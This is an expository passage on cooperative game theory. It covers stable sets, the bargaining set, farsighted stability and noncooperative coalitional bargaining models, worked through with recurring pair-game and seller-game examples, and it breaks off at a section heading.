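
Both running examples can have infinitely many stable sets. In the pair game with a = 1, every imputation belongs to at least one of them, because some player always gets less than ½, and the discriminatory set that fixes that player's share at that amount contains the imputation. The same is true of the seller game, where a straight line from (1, 0, 0) through any imputation gives a stable set. If we don't know which standard a society follows, the theory rules out no division in these games and only shows which divisions can be acceptable together.

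Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted this. They thought that the same physical opportunities could support different social orders, and that custom determined which one prevailed. That is a reasonable description of societies, but an economist who wants to predict the price in the seller game cannot rule out any price from 0 to 1.

For more than twenty years, theorists conjectured that every game had at least one stable set. Lucas disproved this with a ten-player game in *A game with no solution* (1968) and gave the detailed proof the same year in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*. Nisan gives a simplified account that leaves out the five even-numbered players. It uses three regions of imputations, in all of which players 7 and 9 together get less than 1. In region 1, player 1 gets less than 1 while players 3 and 5 get exactly 1 each. In region 3, player 3 is instead the one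 of these three who gets less than 1, and in region 5 it is player 5.

Players 1, 7 and 9 can earn 2 together. They can therefore move from any division in region 1 to one in region 3, where player 1 gets his full 1 and players 7 and 9 can also get more than before. Player 3 can then do the same to player 5, and player 5 to player 1. Nisan compares this to a game of hot potato in which players 7 and 9 gain at every pass. No division outside the three regions blocks any division inside them.

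Now suppose a stable set K contains a division x from region 1. The proof goes round the circle:

1. Choose a division y in region 3 that gives players 7 and 9 more than x. It blocks x, so it can't be in K.
2. Some member z of K must then block y. It has to come from region 5, and it gives players 7 and 9 more still.
3. Choose a division w in region 1 that gives them more than z. It blocks z, so it isn't in K, and some member u of K from region 3 must block it.
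4. But u gives players 7 and 9 more than x did, so u blocks x, and both are in K. This contradicts internal stability.

The same contradiction arises if we start in region 3 or region 5. K must contain a division from at least one of the three regions, because otherwise nothing in K would block the divisions inside them.

Lucas's game has a core, and Shapley and Shubik used it to construct a market with ten traders and ten goods that has no stable set. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* later showed that some games with 14 or more players have neither a stable set nor a core. Stable sets also need not treat equal players equally. Lucas (1968), in *On Solutions for n-Person Games*, describes an eight-player game in which no stable set has the symmetry of the characteristic function. These constructions are elaborate, and small games do not have such problems, but the examples show that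 neither the core nor the stable set can serve as a general prediction.

### Objections and counter-objections

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler took a different approach in the early 1960s. In *Bargaining Sets*, Aumann separates two questions, which coalitions will form and how their members will divide what they earn. The bargaining set takes the coalitions as given and answers the second question.

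An objection here is a complaint by player i against player j, a member of the same coalition, about the current division x. Maschler, Solan and Zamir interpret it in *The bargaining set* as a claim that j should hand over part of his share. Davis and Maschler give the exact conditions in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*.

- Player i objects against j by naming a coalition C that contains i but not j, and a division y of its worth. Player i must get more than under x, and the other members at least as much.
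- Player j counters by naming a coalition D that contains j but not i, and a division of its worth. Every member must get at least as much as under x, and anyone who is also in C at least as much as y offered him.

An objection is justified if j can't counter it. For the given coalitions, the bargaining set consists of the divisions to which nobody has a justified objection.

Suppose players 1 and 2 have formed a pair in the pair game with a = 1 and are considering 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. Player 2 can object by proposing an equal split with player 3. To counter, player 1 must match the 0.5 offered to player 3 and still keep 0.6. That takes 1.1, but the prize is only 1, so the objection is justified. If players 1 and 2 get ½ each, player 2 can ask for more only by offering player 3 less than ½, and player 1 can counter by offering player 3 ½ and keeping ½. The equal split is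 therefore the only division of the pair's prize in the bargaining set. It matches the symmetric stable set, but the bargaining set has no counterpart to the discriminatory stable sets.

In the seller game, the bargaining set agrees with the core. If the seller and buyer 2 have paired and he keeps any gain, she can object by offering buyer 3 a slightly smaller gain. Buyer 2 can't counter without her, because the two buyers earn nothing together. This excludes the cartel, which relied on both buyers refusing to deal.

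Players outside a coalition still affect the terms inside it. Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, consider a parliament of three parties with one vote each and a fourth party with two votes, where three votes win. Suppose the large party forms a coalition with two of the small ones. If we ignored the party left out, the large party would be indispensable, and the nucleolus would give it everything. But the two small partners could also win with the outsider. Once we account for this, the nucleolus gives the large party ½ and each partner ¼. According to the survey by Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, the bargaining set is a larger solution related to the nucleolus. It always contains the nucleolus, so it includes this division too.

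The bargaining set has the great advantage of never being empty. Davis and Maschler proved this for the grand coalition, and Peleg (1963), in *Existence theorem for the bargaining set*, proved it for every way of grouping the players. Davis and Maschler call player i stronger than j if i has a justified objection against j. The main step is to show that this relation can't form a cycle. Suppose it did, and take the coalition with the largest excess among those that the players use in their objections. If this coalition contains the target of another objection, it must also contain the player who raised that objection, because otherwise the target could have used the coalition to counter. Repeating this argument around the cycle shows that the coalition contains every player in the cycle, which is a contradiction because its own objection has to exclude one of them.

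A topological theorem then gives a division at which no member of the coalition is weaker than another. The proof only needs the relation "stronger than" to have no cycles, so it works even though the relation isn't always transitive. In a five-player example from the same paper, player 1 is stronger than player 2 and player 2 is stronger than player 3, but players 1 and 3 are equally strong.

A counter-objection also doesn't remove the incentive to leave a coalition. Suppose all three players in the pair game with a = 0.8 have signed and each gets a third, which is the only division in the bargaining set for the grand coalition. Player 1 can object against player 3 by proposing to take 0.4 each with player 2. Player 3 can counter by making player 2 the same offer. This shows that player 1 has no better claim than player 3, but either pair would still gain by leaving.

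## Looking ahead: what follows an objection

Whether a pair gains by leaving depends on what the other players do next. Harsanyi criticized stable sets on this basis in 1974. He argued that a coalition may raise an objection just to provoke a response that leaves its members better off than they were at the start.

Ray and Vohra illustrate his criticism with an example by Licun Xue (1998), which has two players and three states. Each player gets 1 in state A, 0 in B and 10 in C. The only possible moves are from A to B, by player 1, and from B to C, by player 2. Player 1 would lose by going to B, so nothing blocks A, and the only stable set consists of A and C. But player 2 would immediately move from B to C, so player 1 will leave A if she looks one step further ahead.

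### Judging a move by where it ends

A farsighted objection to a state is a chain of moves that starts there and meets two conditions:

- Each move is one that the coalition making it has the power to make.
- Every member of that coalition gets more at the end of the chain than at the state from which the coalition moves.

Players ignore payoffs along the way. In Xue's example, player 1 compares 10 with 1 and player 2 compares 10 with 0, so there is a farsighted objection to A that ends at C.

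Looking ahead can also remove an objection. Consider again the cartel of three identical firms, now with a unit cost of 2 and a market price of 14 minus total output. If all three cooperate, each earns 12. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that leaves earns 16 and the others earn 8 each. If all three compete, each earns 9.

A firm that looks only at the next step will therefore leave. But its two former partners then have 8 each, and either can get 9 by leaving too, which reduces the first firm's profit to 9. If firms can split but never merge again, we can work backwards. Three separate firms cannot split further, so that state lasts. A cartel of two doesn't last, because either member prefers 9 to 8. Leaving the cartel of three can therefore lead only to 9 each, so no firm leaves.

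The same reasoning can protect a ruling group. In a political model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2008), which Ray and Vohra recount, three rulers with power 4, 5 and 6 share a prize of 1 in proportion to their power. Members who together hold more than half the group's power can expel the rest. Players 1 and 2 could expel player 3 and raise their shares from 4/15 and 5/15 to 4/9 and 5/9. But player 2 would then hold more than half the remaining power and could expel player 1. The weaker member of any pair faces this danger and refuses to join, so all three stay in power even though their division is outside the core.

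Looking ahead does not change the core in the two running examples, where every subgroup is free to leave, as long as coalitions can only split. Ray and Vohra show that this backward reasoning leaves the core unchanged, as Ray's test of credible coalitions did.

### The farsighted stable set

If players can regroup, there may be no last state from which to work backwards. A farsighted stable set avoids this problem in the same way as an ordinary stable set. No state in the set has a farsighted objection that ends at another state in the set, and every state outside the set has a farsighted objection that ends at a state in it.

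This definition answers Harsanyi's criticism. Suppose a coalition leaves a state in the set to provoke a reaction that ends at another state in the set, where its members are better off. The whole sequence is then a farsighted objection between two states in the set, which the definition forbids. In Xue's example, the only farsighted stable set consists of C alone.

For the three firms, the full cartel with 12 each is a farsighted stable set by itself, even if firms can merge again. Three separate firms all gain by merging. If two firms are in a cartel and one is outside, a cartel member can leave to get all three to merge, which raises its profit from 8 to 12.

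### Who sets the outsiders' payoffs

Harsanyi used imputations as his states, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had. A coalition could move to any imputation that gave its own members no more than they could earn together, whatever it gave everyone else. This freedom to set outsiders' payoffs is harmless in an ordinary objection, since the objectors look only at their own shares, but in a chain of objections those payoffs determine who will want to move next.

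In *The Farsighted Stable Set*, Ray and Vohra (2013) use the pair game with a = ½ to show what goes wrong. Payoffs are scaled here so that the three players together earn 1. Suppose each player has 1/3 and player 3 wants 2/3.

1. Player 3 takes 0, which he can always get alone, and assigns the whole prize to player 1.
2. Player 2, who now has 0, takes 0 and assigns the whole prize to player 3.
3. Players 1 and 2, who both have 0, adopt (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). They may do so because their shares add up to 1/3, which is less than the ½ they can earn together.

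Everyone who moves ends up with more than he had when he moved, so this is a farsighted objection under Harsanyi's definition. In reality, though, no player could give the whole prize to someone else by walking out. No such chain can end at the equal division. The three players can't all gain by moving from one imputation to another, so the last move must come from a smaller coalition, and a pair can't earn the 2/3 that the equal division gives it.

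Béal, Durieu and Solal (2008) proved that this happens in nearly every game. Harsanyi's version always selects a single imputation, which is never in the interior of the core, where every smaller coalition gets strictly more than its worth. In one four-player game, a player who adds nothing to any coalition can get 4 of the total of 6.

Ray and Vohra's remedy is coalitional sovereignty. A state now records which coalitions exist as well as what each player gets. A coalition that moves can choose how to divide its own worth, but coalitions that lose no members to it keep their membership and payoffs. For some results, Ray and Vohra also require that when a player leaves a coalition, the payoffs of the partners left behind all rise, all fall or all stay the same.

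### A link back to the core

With this restriction, Ray and Vohra found that the core, although defined by immediate objections alone, still helps identify stable divisions when players look ahead. They call an efficient division separable if, whenever one or more non-overlapping coalitions can each earn the shares it gives their members and at least one player is left out, some coalition of the left-out players can earn its members' shares too. A division can be the only payoff in a farsighted stable set if and only if it is separable. In a superadditive game, every separable division is in the core, and every division in the interior of the core is separable.

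The pair game with a = ½ shows how the proof works. Suppose the three players have signed for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). They can reach the equal division if player 2 leaves first. Players 1 and 3 can earn only ½ together, so at least one of them now has less than 1/3, and he leaves too. Everyone then has 0, including player 1, who started with 0.6, so all three sign for 1/3 each. The same chain leads to any division in the interior of the core, because every pair gets more in such a division than it could earn on its own.

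The result makes the core more robust but doesn't narrow it down. Every division in its interior is stable by itself, so the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (2023) finds a similar link in markets where pairs of applicants look for jobs together. There, a single matching is a farsighted stable set exactly when no coalition can block it.

Some games that have no ordinary stable set also have a farsighted one. In Lucas's ten-player game, the allocation that gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered player is separable, so it forms a farsighted stable set. Ray and Vohra left open whether every game with transferable utility has such a set.

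When no division is separable, a farsighted stable set must contain several payoffs. In the pair game with a = 1, the three equal splits between two players still form a farsighted stable set. In the seller game, each farsighted stable set fixes the seller's payoff at some c strictly between 0 and 1 and contains every way of sharing the rest between the buyers. If the seller has less than c, she can withdraw, which leaves everyone with 0, and then all three sign an agreement that gives her c. If she has more than c, the two buyers can withdraw together, with the same result. Since c is less than 1, none of these sets contains the core division (1, 0, 0).

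This prediction is fragile. If all three players together could earn 1.01 instead of 1, the core would have an interior and all these sets would disappear, leaving only single divisions in which the seller gets more than 0.99. An extra 0.01 changes the prediction from any price at all to a price of nearly 1, which is hard to believe of real bargainers. The published version of *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2015) suggests that in games where every coalition either wins or loses, single-payoff and multi-payoff sets never occur together.

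### Hopeful and cautious players

A farsighted objection needs only one favourable chain of moves, even if later movers would prefer a different move. Suppose that in Xue's example player 2 can also move from B to a fourth state, D, where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 20. Player 2 would choose D, so player 1 should stay at A. But the farsighted stable set still excludes A, because the chain through B to C would make both players better off.

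Michael Chwe proposed a more cautious test in 1994. A set of states is consistent if it contains exactly the states from which every possible move is risky. A move from x to y is risky if y, or the end of some farsighted objection to y, is in the set and leaves at least one of the movers no better off than at x. Chwe proved that one consistent set contains all the others, and called it the largest consistent set. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) uses his framework to study which voting rules can maintain themselves, and finds that a forward-looking test admits more of them.

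Caution can be as mistaken as hope. The table compares the example with a version in which player 2 prefers C.

| | Player 2 prefers D | Player 2 prefers C |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs at C | 10, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Payoffs at D | 0, 20 | 0, 10 |
| Player 1's best choice at A | Stay | Leave |
| Farsighted stable set | C, D | C, D |
| Largest consistent set | A, C, D | A, C, D |

Neither solution depends on whether player 2 prefers C or D. The farsighted stable set wrongly excludes A when player 2 prefers D, and the largest consistent set wrongly includes A when player 2 prefers C.

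### Best moves and shared expectations

Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, address this by requiring maximality, which means that a coalition never makes a move if another move available to it would end better for all its members. They also require everyone to hold the same expectations about what will happen next from each state, however the players got there. A stronger version of maximality also rules out a move if any coalition that shares a member with the one about to move has an alternative that would end better for all its own members.

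The requirement of shared expectations rules out the farsighted stable sets of the seller game. Suppose c = 0.5 and the current division is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). For both buyers to withdraw, buyer 2 must expect more than 0.35 afterwards. If the division is instead (0.6, 0.05, 0.35), buyer 3 must expect more than 0.35. Withdrawing from either division leads to the same state, in which everyone has 0 and the buyers will have only 0.5 to share. That is too little to give both buyers more than 0.35, so the players' expectations in that state must depend on which division the buyers rejected.

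Dutta and Vohra find other solutions to this game when expectations ignore the past. One contains the divisions (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The seller can't use a breakdown to raise its share from 0.4 to 0.7, because everyone expects all three players to agree to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) afterwards.

In *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, Vohra and Ray (2018) let expectations depend on the past but make maximality stricter by requiring that no coalition have a better move at any point. A farsighted stable set with only one payoff meets this requirement, because every chain ends with the same payoffs and nobody can gain by changing course. This covers competitive outcomes in an exchange economy, provided traders strictly prefer mixtures of equally good bundles to the bundles themselves.

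Sets with several payoffs can fail. One example is the parliament with three one-vote parties and one two-vote party, where three votes win. In one farsighted stable set, the smallest possible winning coalitions form, and the large party gets 2/3 and each small party 1/3 whenever they are in the winning coalition. Suppose all four parties are in government, parties 1 and 2 get nothing, party 3 gets 0.36 and the large party gets 0.64. The large party can gain by forming a new government with party 1 or party 2, which would leave party 3 with nothing, but party 3 can resign first. If the other three share its 0.36 equally, the large party has 0.76, more than it gets anywhere in the stable set. Parties 1 and 2, with 0.12 each, can then form a government with party 3 in which each of the three gets 1/3.

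To prevent such interference, the set would need a state that punishes party 3 without hurting its partners, but no state here gives party 3 nothing and parties 1 and 2 a third each. By Ray and Vohra's (2019) main theorem, a set passes the strict test if it always contains such a punishment and no coalition can use its own resources to move its members from one accepted payoff to a better one. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma in their published proof. The lemma holds if what happens to the players left behind in a broken coalition doesn't depend on outsiders, and Newton (2021) notes in a corrigendum that such conditions fit the idea of coalitional sovereignty. Dutta and Vohra had already proved the single-payoff case for their own version of maximality.

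Much of the theory's predictive power comes from these assumptions about expectations. *Farsighted Stability With Heterogeneous Expectations* (Bloch and van den Nouweland, 2019) shows that far more states are stable if players can disagree about what will follow. Vohra and Ray report that Dutta and Vartiainen (2018) let expectations depend on the past and allow a state to be final after some histories but not others. In games where merging always adds worth, every feasible division that gives all players a positive share is then stable.

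### Moves in real time

Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray (2003) replaced chains of objections with a process that unfolds over time. Players receive a payoff in every period and value a state by the discounted stream of payoffs they expect from it. A coalition moves only if the move raises this value for all its members and no other move would be better for all of them. If some coalition has a strictly profitable move, the state must change. Players' expectations must match the moves that follow.

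In Xue's three-state example, player 1 gives up 1 in every period and gets 0 once, then 10 in every later period. She moves if 10δ > 1, so even a rather impatient player will do so. Among the three firms, patience has the opposite effect. If the other two separate one period after a firm leaves, and all three then stay apart, the deserter gets 16 once and 9 from then on. Leaving pays if

16(1 − δ) + 9δ > 12,

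which means δ < 4/7. But if the three firms re-form their cartel one period after the split, the deserter gains 4 in one period and loses only 3 in the next. Leaving then pays at any discount factor below 1, a temptation that we miss if we judge a chain only by its end.

Konishi and Ray show that any core division can be the resting point of such a process. Their model doesn't specify which coalition moves first, and Ray and Vohra warn that coordination can fail as a result. In their example, players 2 and 3 can move together to a state that pays them 5 each, or to one that pays them 1 each but allows a further move. From the second state, player 2 can secure 20 for herself and 10 for player 3, and player 3 can do the reverse. Each wants to move first, and no continuation is stable under Xue's theory, which evaluates whole paths of moves. If a lottery picks the mover, the second state is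 worth about 15 to each player, so they won't settle for 5. Ray and Vohra prove that, with a protocol of this general kind and coalitions that can only split, the resting points in superadditive games are exactly the core divisions.

Real players may look only a few steps ahead. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models countries that look a fixed number of steps ahead and accept a sequence of moves only if it leaves them with at least what they could get alone. A country that looks one step ahead is shortsighted. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) gives a condition under which, when all players are shortsighted, the core and the stable set both exist even though coalitions affect one another. For one class of preferences, the two also coincide and the players are sure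 to reach a stable outcome.

In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) uses Konishi and Ray's framework to ask separately whether players reach full cooperation and whether it lasts once they do. In his model, groups can build new agreements on earlier ones, and cancelling an agreement also cancels every wider agreement built on it. Signatories to a new agreement receive what they had without it plus a share of the gain.

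Heitzig proves that full cooperation, once reached, lasts at every discount factor. The three-firm example shows how these contracts remove the temptation to leave. If the firms signed separately, cancelling the agreement leaves all three separate, so a firm that leaves gets 9 at once instead of 16. If firms 2 and 3 had already merged, firm 1 could return to 16 by cancelling the wider agreement, but it already has more than 16 because that agreement added 4 to the total and gave each firm a share.

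Reaching full cooperation is harder. Heitzig proves that players reach it if there are three of them, if they are very impatient, or if they all prefer every form of full cooperation to every partial arrangement. In other cases, a player may refuse to sign now because a different starting point would give her a better share. If the player who holds out keeps changing, the group could form and dissolve smaller agreements for ever. Heitzig rules out cycles that follow a fixed schedule, but whether random ones can occur remains open.

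## How a game of offers and responses works

In the models with farsighted players, the outcome can depend on which coalition moves first. Many of those models don't specify this, but a bargaining game does so in its protocol.

### One round

Suppose player 1 makes the first proposal in the pair game with a = 0.8. He names a coalition that includes himself and a division of its worth, such as a pair with player 2 in which he keeps 0.45 and she gets 0.35. If she accepts, the two leave with those shares and player 3 earns 0 alone. If she refuses, someone makes a new proposal in the next round. If player 1 instead names all three players, the other two respond in a set order, and one refusal ends the round. Players who never agree get nothing.

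A protocol has to settle several other matters, most of which Ray and Vohra discuss:

- **Who proposes after a refusal.** Under the first-rejector rule it is the player who refused, and under the random-proposer rule a lottery decides. Ray and Vohra cover both with one number, μ, the probability that the rejector proposes next. The other players still bargaining have equal chances of proposing if she doesn't.
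- **How many must accept.** Most models require every member of the proposed coalition to agree. Majority voting fits the same format if any majority is worth the whole prize.
- **What delay costs.** It may shrink the prize, cost each player a fixed sum, or risk a collapse of the talks.
- **Whether a player can walk out** and take what she could earn elsewhere.
- **How long agreements last.** They may bind for ever, expire, or stay open to renegotiation if all the signatories consent.
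- **When the money arrives.** Some models pay everyone once all coalitions have formed, others in every period.

The order in which responders answer usually matters less. In the random-proposer game, it does not critically affect the result (Okada 2014, *Cooperation and Institution in Games*).

### Selten's model

Okada traces this literature to a game that Reinhard Selten circulated as *A noncooperative model of characteristic function bargaining* (Selten 1980) and published the following year. One player holds the initiative and can either pass it on or propose a coalition, a division and a first responder. A responder who refuses takes over the initiative. A responder who accepts chooses the next one, until every member of the coalition has agreed. The coalition then forms, the game ends and outsiders get nothing. Players don't discount future payoffs, so a refusal doesn't in itself reduce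 what anyone can get.

Selten looked for equilibria in stationary strategies, in which a player's action depends only on the current situation and not on how the talks reached it. Let qᵢ be what player i expects to get when he has the initiative. He can always obtain the initiative by refusing, so he accepts nothing less than qᵢ. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, restates Selten's theorem, which says that a list of demands can arise in such an equilibrium exactly when

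- q(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, and
- every player belongs to some coalition S with q(S) = v(S).

If the first condition failed, an initiator could meet the demands of everyone else in S and keep more than his own demand. If the second failed for some player, no coalition could give him what he demands.

The first condition is the core inequality, but the demands may add up to more than v(N), since some players will be left out. In the pair game with a = 1, a demand of ½ from each player satisfies both conditions. So do demands of 0.3 from player 1 and 0.7 from each of the others, in which case player 1 can join either of them. In the seller game any price p from 0 to 1 is possible, with the seller demanding p and each buyer demanding 1 − p. Even two players who divide a prize of 1 can settle on any division, because the conditions require only that their demands add up to 1.

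### Two players taking turns

Rubinstein's game of alternating offers removes this indeterminacy by making delay costly. The two players have 1 to divide, and both discount by δ. Suppose that whoever proposes always keeps the same share x. A responder who refuses will propose a round later and get x then, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore offers δx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ).

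The responder gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 and the responder about 0.474. If the proposer offered less, the responder would refuse, and the proposer would get 0.474 a round later, worth only 0.426 today.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even if strategies may depend on everything that has happened. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M and m be the upper and lower limits of what a proposer can get in any such equilibrium.

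1. A responder who refuses can get at most M in the next round, so she accepts any offer above δM today. The proposer can therefore secure 1 − δM, which means m ≥ 1 − δM.
2. A responder who refuses gets at least m in the next round, so she won't accept less than δm. Hence M ≤ 1 − δm.
3. Putting the first inequality into the second gives M ≤ 1 − δ + δ²M, or M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). The first inequality then gives m ≥ 1/(1 + δ).

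Since m can't be larger than M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

A player gets a larger share in this game if he is more patient. If the players have discount factors δ₁ and δ₂ and player 1 proposes first, his share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, he gets 0.714 if he proposes first and 0.643 if player 2 does.

The form of the delay cost matters a great deal, though. If each round instead costs each player a fixed sum, player 1, who proposes first, gets the whole prize when his cost is lower than player 2's, and at most player 2's cost per round when it is higher. A tiny difference in costs can therefore decide who gets nearly all of the prize. The uniqueness result also needs a prize that players can divide finely. If players can split a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is again an equilibrium outcome. Binmore and colleagues think real bargainers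 usually measure money more finely than their own impatience, in which case the result holds.

In another version of the game, the responder can refuse an offer and then leave for a sum e elsewhere. With δ = 0.9, an alternative worth 0.4 has no effect because she gets 0.474 by staying, while one worth 0.6 raises her payoff to exactly 0.6. Shaked found several equilibria when a player can leave only after the other side has refused her offer, because her threat to leave is credible in some of them and not in others.

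### More players who must all agree

Now let n players divide 1, with smaller coalitions worth nothing, so that everyone has to accept. In a stationary equilibrium all responders have the same acceptance threshold, m. The proposer pays m to each of the other n − 1 players and keeps 1 − (n − 1)m. A responder who refuses gets that larger share with probability μ and otherwise gets m again, so

m = δ{μ[1 − (n − 1)m] + (1 − μ)m},

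which Ray solves as

m = δμ/((1 − δ) + δμn).

With three players, μ = 1 and δ = 0.9, this gives each responder 0.9/2.8, or about 0.321, and the proposer keeps about 0.357. The table shows the proposer's share for other values. The middle column is for the random-proposer rule with equal chances.

| Discount factor | μ = 1 | μ = 1/3 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.846 |
| 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.514 |
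| 0.99 | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.355 |

The proposer's advantage over each responder is 1 − nm, which equals (1 − δ)/((1 − δ) + δμn). If μ is positive, the numerator approaches 0 and the denominator approaches μn as δ approaches 1, so all shares approach 1/n. If μ is 0, a player who refuses never proposes next, so the threshold m is 0 and the proposer keeps everything, however patient the players are.

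A fixed rotation gives a slightly different result. The next player in line has more to gain from refusing than the one after her, so the stationary shares are in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², or 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299 with δ = 0.9. The shares also become equal as δ approaches 1.

### How history brings back almost any division

With three or more players, the stationary equilibrium is no longer the only subgame perfect one. Shaked showed this for three players who propose in rotation when δ is at least ½. Binmore and colleagues describe his construction using "states" that all the players track.

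Suppose player 1 proposes first and the division to be supported is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In the opening state, everyone proposes this division and accepts any offer of at least δ times his share in it. Each of the three players also has his own state, in which everyone proposes to give him the whole prize and the other two accept 0. If a proposer asks for more than the current state allows him, the state changes before anyone responds. The new state is that of another player to whom he offered less than ½.

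If player 1 proposes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), player 2 refuses, even though this would triple her share, because the state has changed to the one that rewards her. In the next round she will ask for the whole prize, which is worth 0.9 to her today. Players 1 and 3 will agree to get 0, because after a refusal the state stays the same and they will be offered 0 again. Player 3 can't do better by asking for something for himself when it is his turn to propose, because the state then changes to reward one of the others, who refuses, and he still ends up with 0. Player 1 therefore does best to propose (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) at the start.

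The argument works for any target division. A proposer who keeps something has less than 1 to offer the other two, so at least one of them gets less than ½ and would rather wait for the whole prize. With n players, at least one of the n − 1 responders gets less than 1/(n − 1). Ray shows that similar punishments work under his more general protocol whenever δ > 1/(n − 1). The construction fails with two players because δ would have to be above 1.

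These punishments can hold a deviator to a payoff of zero, so, as Ray notes, they can also support agreements that waste part or all of the prize. Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000) add in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* that agreement may come late.

Some theorists respond by changing the game. In *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021), a refusal hurts only the player whose offer failed, who drops out with probability 1 − δ. The paper's example is Belgium after the 2019 election, where the largest party had the first chance to form a government but the eventual coalition excluded it. Shaked's punishments fail here because a responder offered 0 has a reason to refuse, since the proposer may then drop out and leave her to divide the prize with one rival. Each player's expected payoff is the same in all subgame perfect equilibria, though the players may reach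 it in many ways. The proposer is now at a disadvantage. With two players, he gets δ/(1 + δ) and the responder gets 1/(1 + δ).

In Selten's *A Demand Commitment Model of Coalition Bargaining*, players commit temporarily to payoff demands in a game that has to end. When everyone must agree, equal division is the only subgame perfect outcome, even if strategies don't have to be stationary.

### Should strategies ignore the past?

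Most work on coalitions keeps the original kind of game and considers only stationary equilibria, in which a player's strategy can depend only on who is still bargaining and, for a responder, on the current offer. Ray calls this restriction a "retreat" and admits that the embarrassing number of other equilibria explains it but doesn't exactly justify it.

One argument for stationary strategies is that they are simpler, because players who use them don't have to keep track of the current state or agree on whom to reward next, as Shaked's players must. After the proposal of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, Shaked's players must all expect player 2 to get everything and player 3 nothing, although both received the same offer.

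Chatterjee and Sabourian turned this into a theorem by assuming that players dislike complicated strategies. They represent each strategy as a machine with finitely many states. In equilibrium, players then behave in a stationary way and delay is limited. The dislike of complexity alone doesn't narrow the range of possible divisions, because the model uses Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. The model selects the stationary subgame perfect division only when they add noise to the players' behaviour. Predicting a particular division therefore takes more than a dislike of complexity, although later work such as *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* cites the result as showing that nothing is lost by assuming stationarity if players dislike complexity.

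Binmore and colleagues object that stationarity restricts what players believe as well as what they do. Suppose player 1's strategy is to offer an equal split, but he has demanded 60:40 in every round so far. Under stationarity, player 2 must still expect him to offer an equal split next time, though few people would ignore so much evidence. In a stationary equilibrium that ends in immediate agreement, she would never see such a run of demands. But her expectations about what would follow a refusal determine which offers she accepts in the first round, so the objection still applies to the prediction.

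Selten's game showed that stationarity does not always lead to a single prediction. Anesi and Duggan (2018), in *Existence and indeterminacy of Markovian equilibria in dynamic bargaining games*, study negotiations in which each agreement becomes the status quo for the next round. Under fairly weak conditions, sufficiently patient players have a continuum of stationary equilibria. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) let players announce before each vote that they will reject anything below a chosen minimum, and this commitment binds them with a given probability. When everyone must agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, even if strategies ignore past play. Efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

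## When the player who rejects makes the next offer

If players discount the future and all must agree, stationary strategies lead to a single division. In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) apply stationary strategies to games in which smaller coalitions can also earn something. Their model resembles Selten's, except that delay lowers payoffs and the players outside a coalition keep bargaining after it forms.

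### The threshold equations

The game follows the first-rejector rule, and a coalition that has formed leaves for good with its agreed shares. A player who refuses will propose a round later, so his acceptance threshold mᵢ is δ times what he can get as a proposer. When he proposes, he need not pay his partners more than their thresholds. He therefore looks for the coalition that leaves him the most after he has paid them:

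mᵢ = δ × the largest value of [v(S) − the sum of mⱼ over the other members j of S],

where S can be any coalition that contains i and consists of players still bargaining. There is one equation for each player, and a new set of equations whenever a coalition leaves. The equations assume that every player makes an offer the others accept.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, proves that the equations have exactly one solution. The proof starts from a surprising fact, which is that a player's best coalition never includes anyone with a lower threshold than his own. Suppose S is the best coalition for player i, and write m(S) for the sum of its members' thresholds. His equation then becomes

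(1 − δ)mᵢ = δ[v(S) − m(S)].

Any partner j could propose S himself, so (1 − δ)mⱼ is at least as large as the right-hand side, and mⱼ ≥ mᵢ.

Suppose there were two solutions. Among the players whose thresholds differ between them, let k be the one with the highest threshold in either solution. In the solution where k has that threshold, his partners all have thresholds at least as high as his. None of them can have a higher threshold in the other solution, because k's was the highest that differed. Player k could therefore form the same coalition there without giving his partners more, so his threshold there could not be lower. This is a contradiction, because his thresholds differ and we chose the higher one. Uniqueness depends on the protocol. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) gives examples with several stationary payoffs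 when a lottery picks each proposer.

There is also a simple way to find the solution. If all c members of a coalition C have the same threshold t, then t = δ[v(C) − (c − 1)t], which gives

t = δv(C)/(1 + δ(c − 1)).

We calculate this number for every coalition and assign the highest value to the members of the coalition that has it. If several coalitions tie, the members of all of them receive that value. We then repeat the search for the remaining players, who can include anyone from the first group by giving that person their threshold.

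### The pair game

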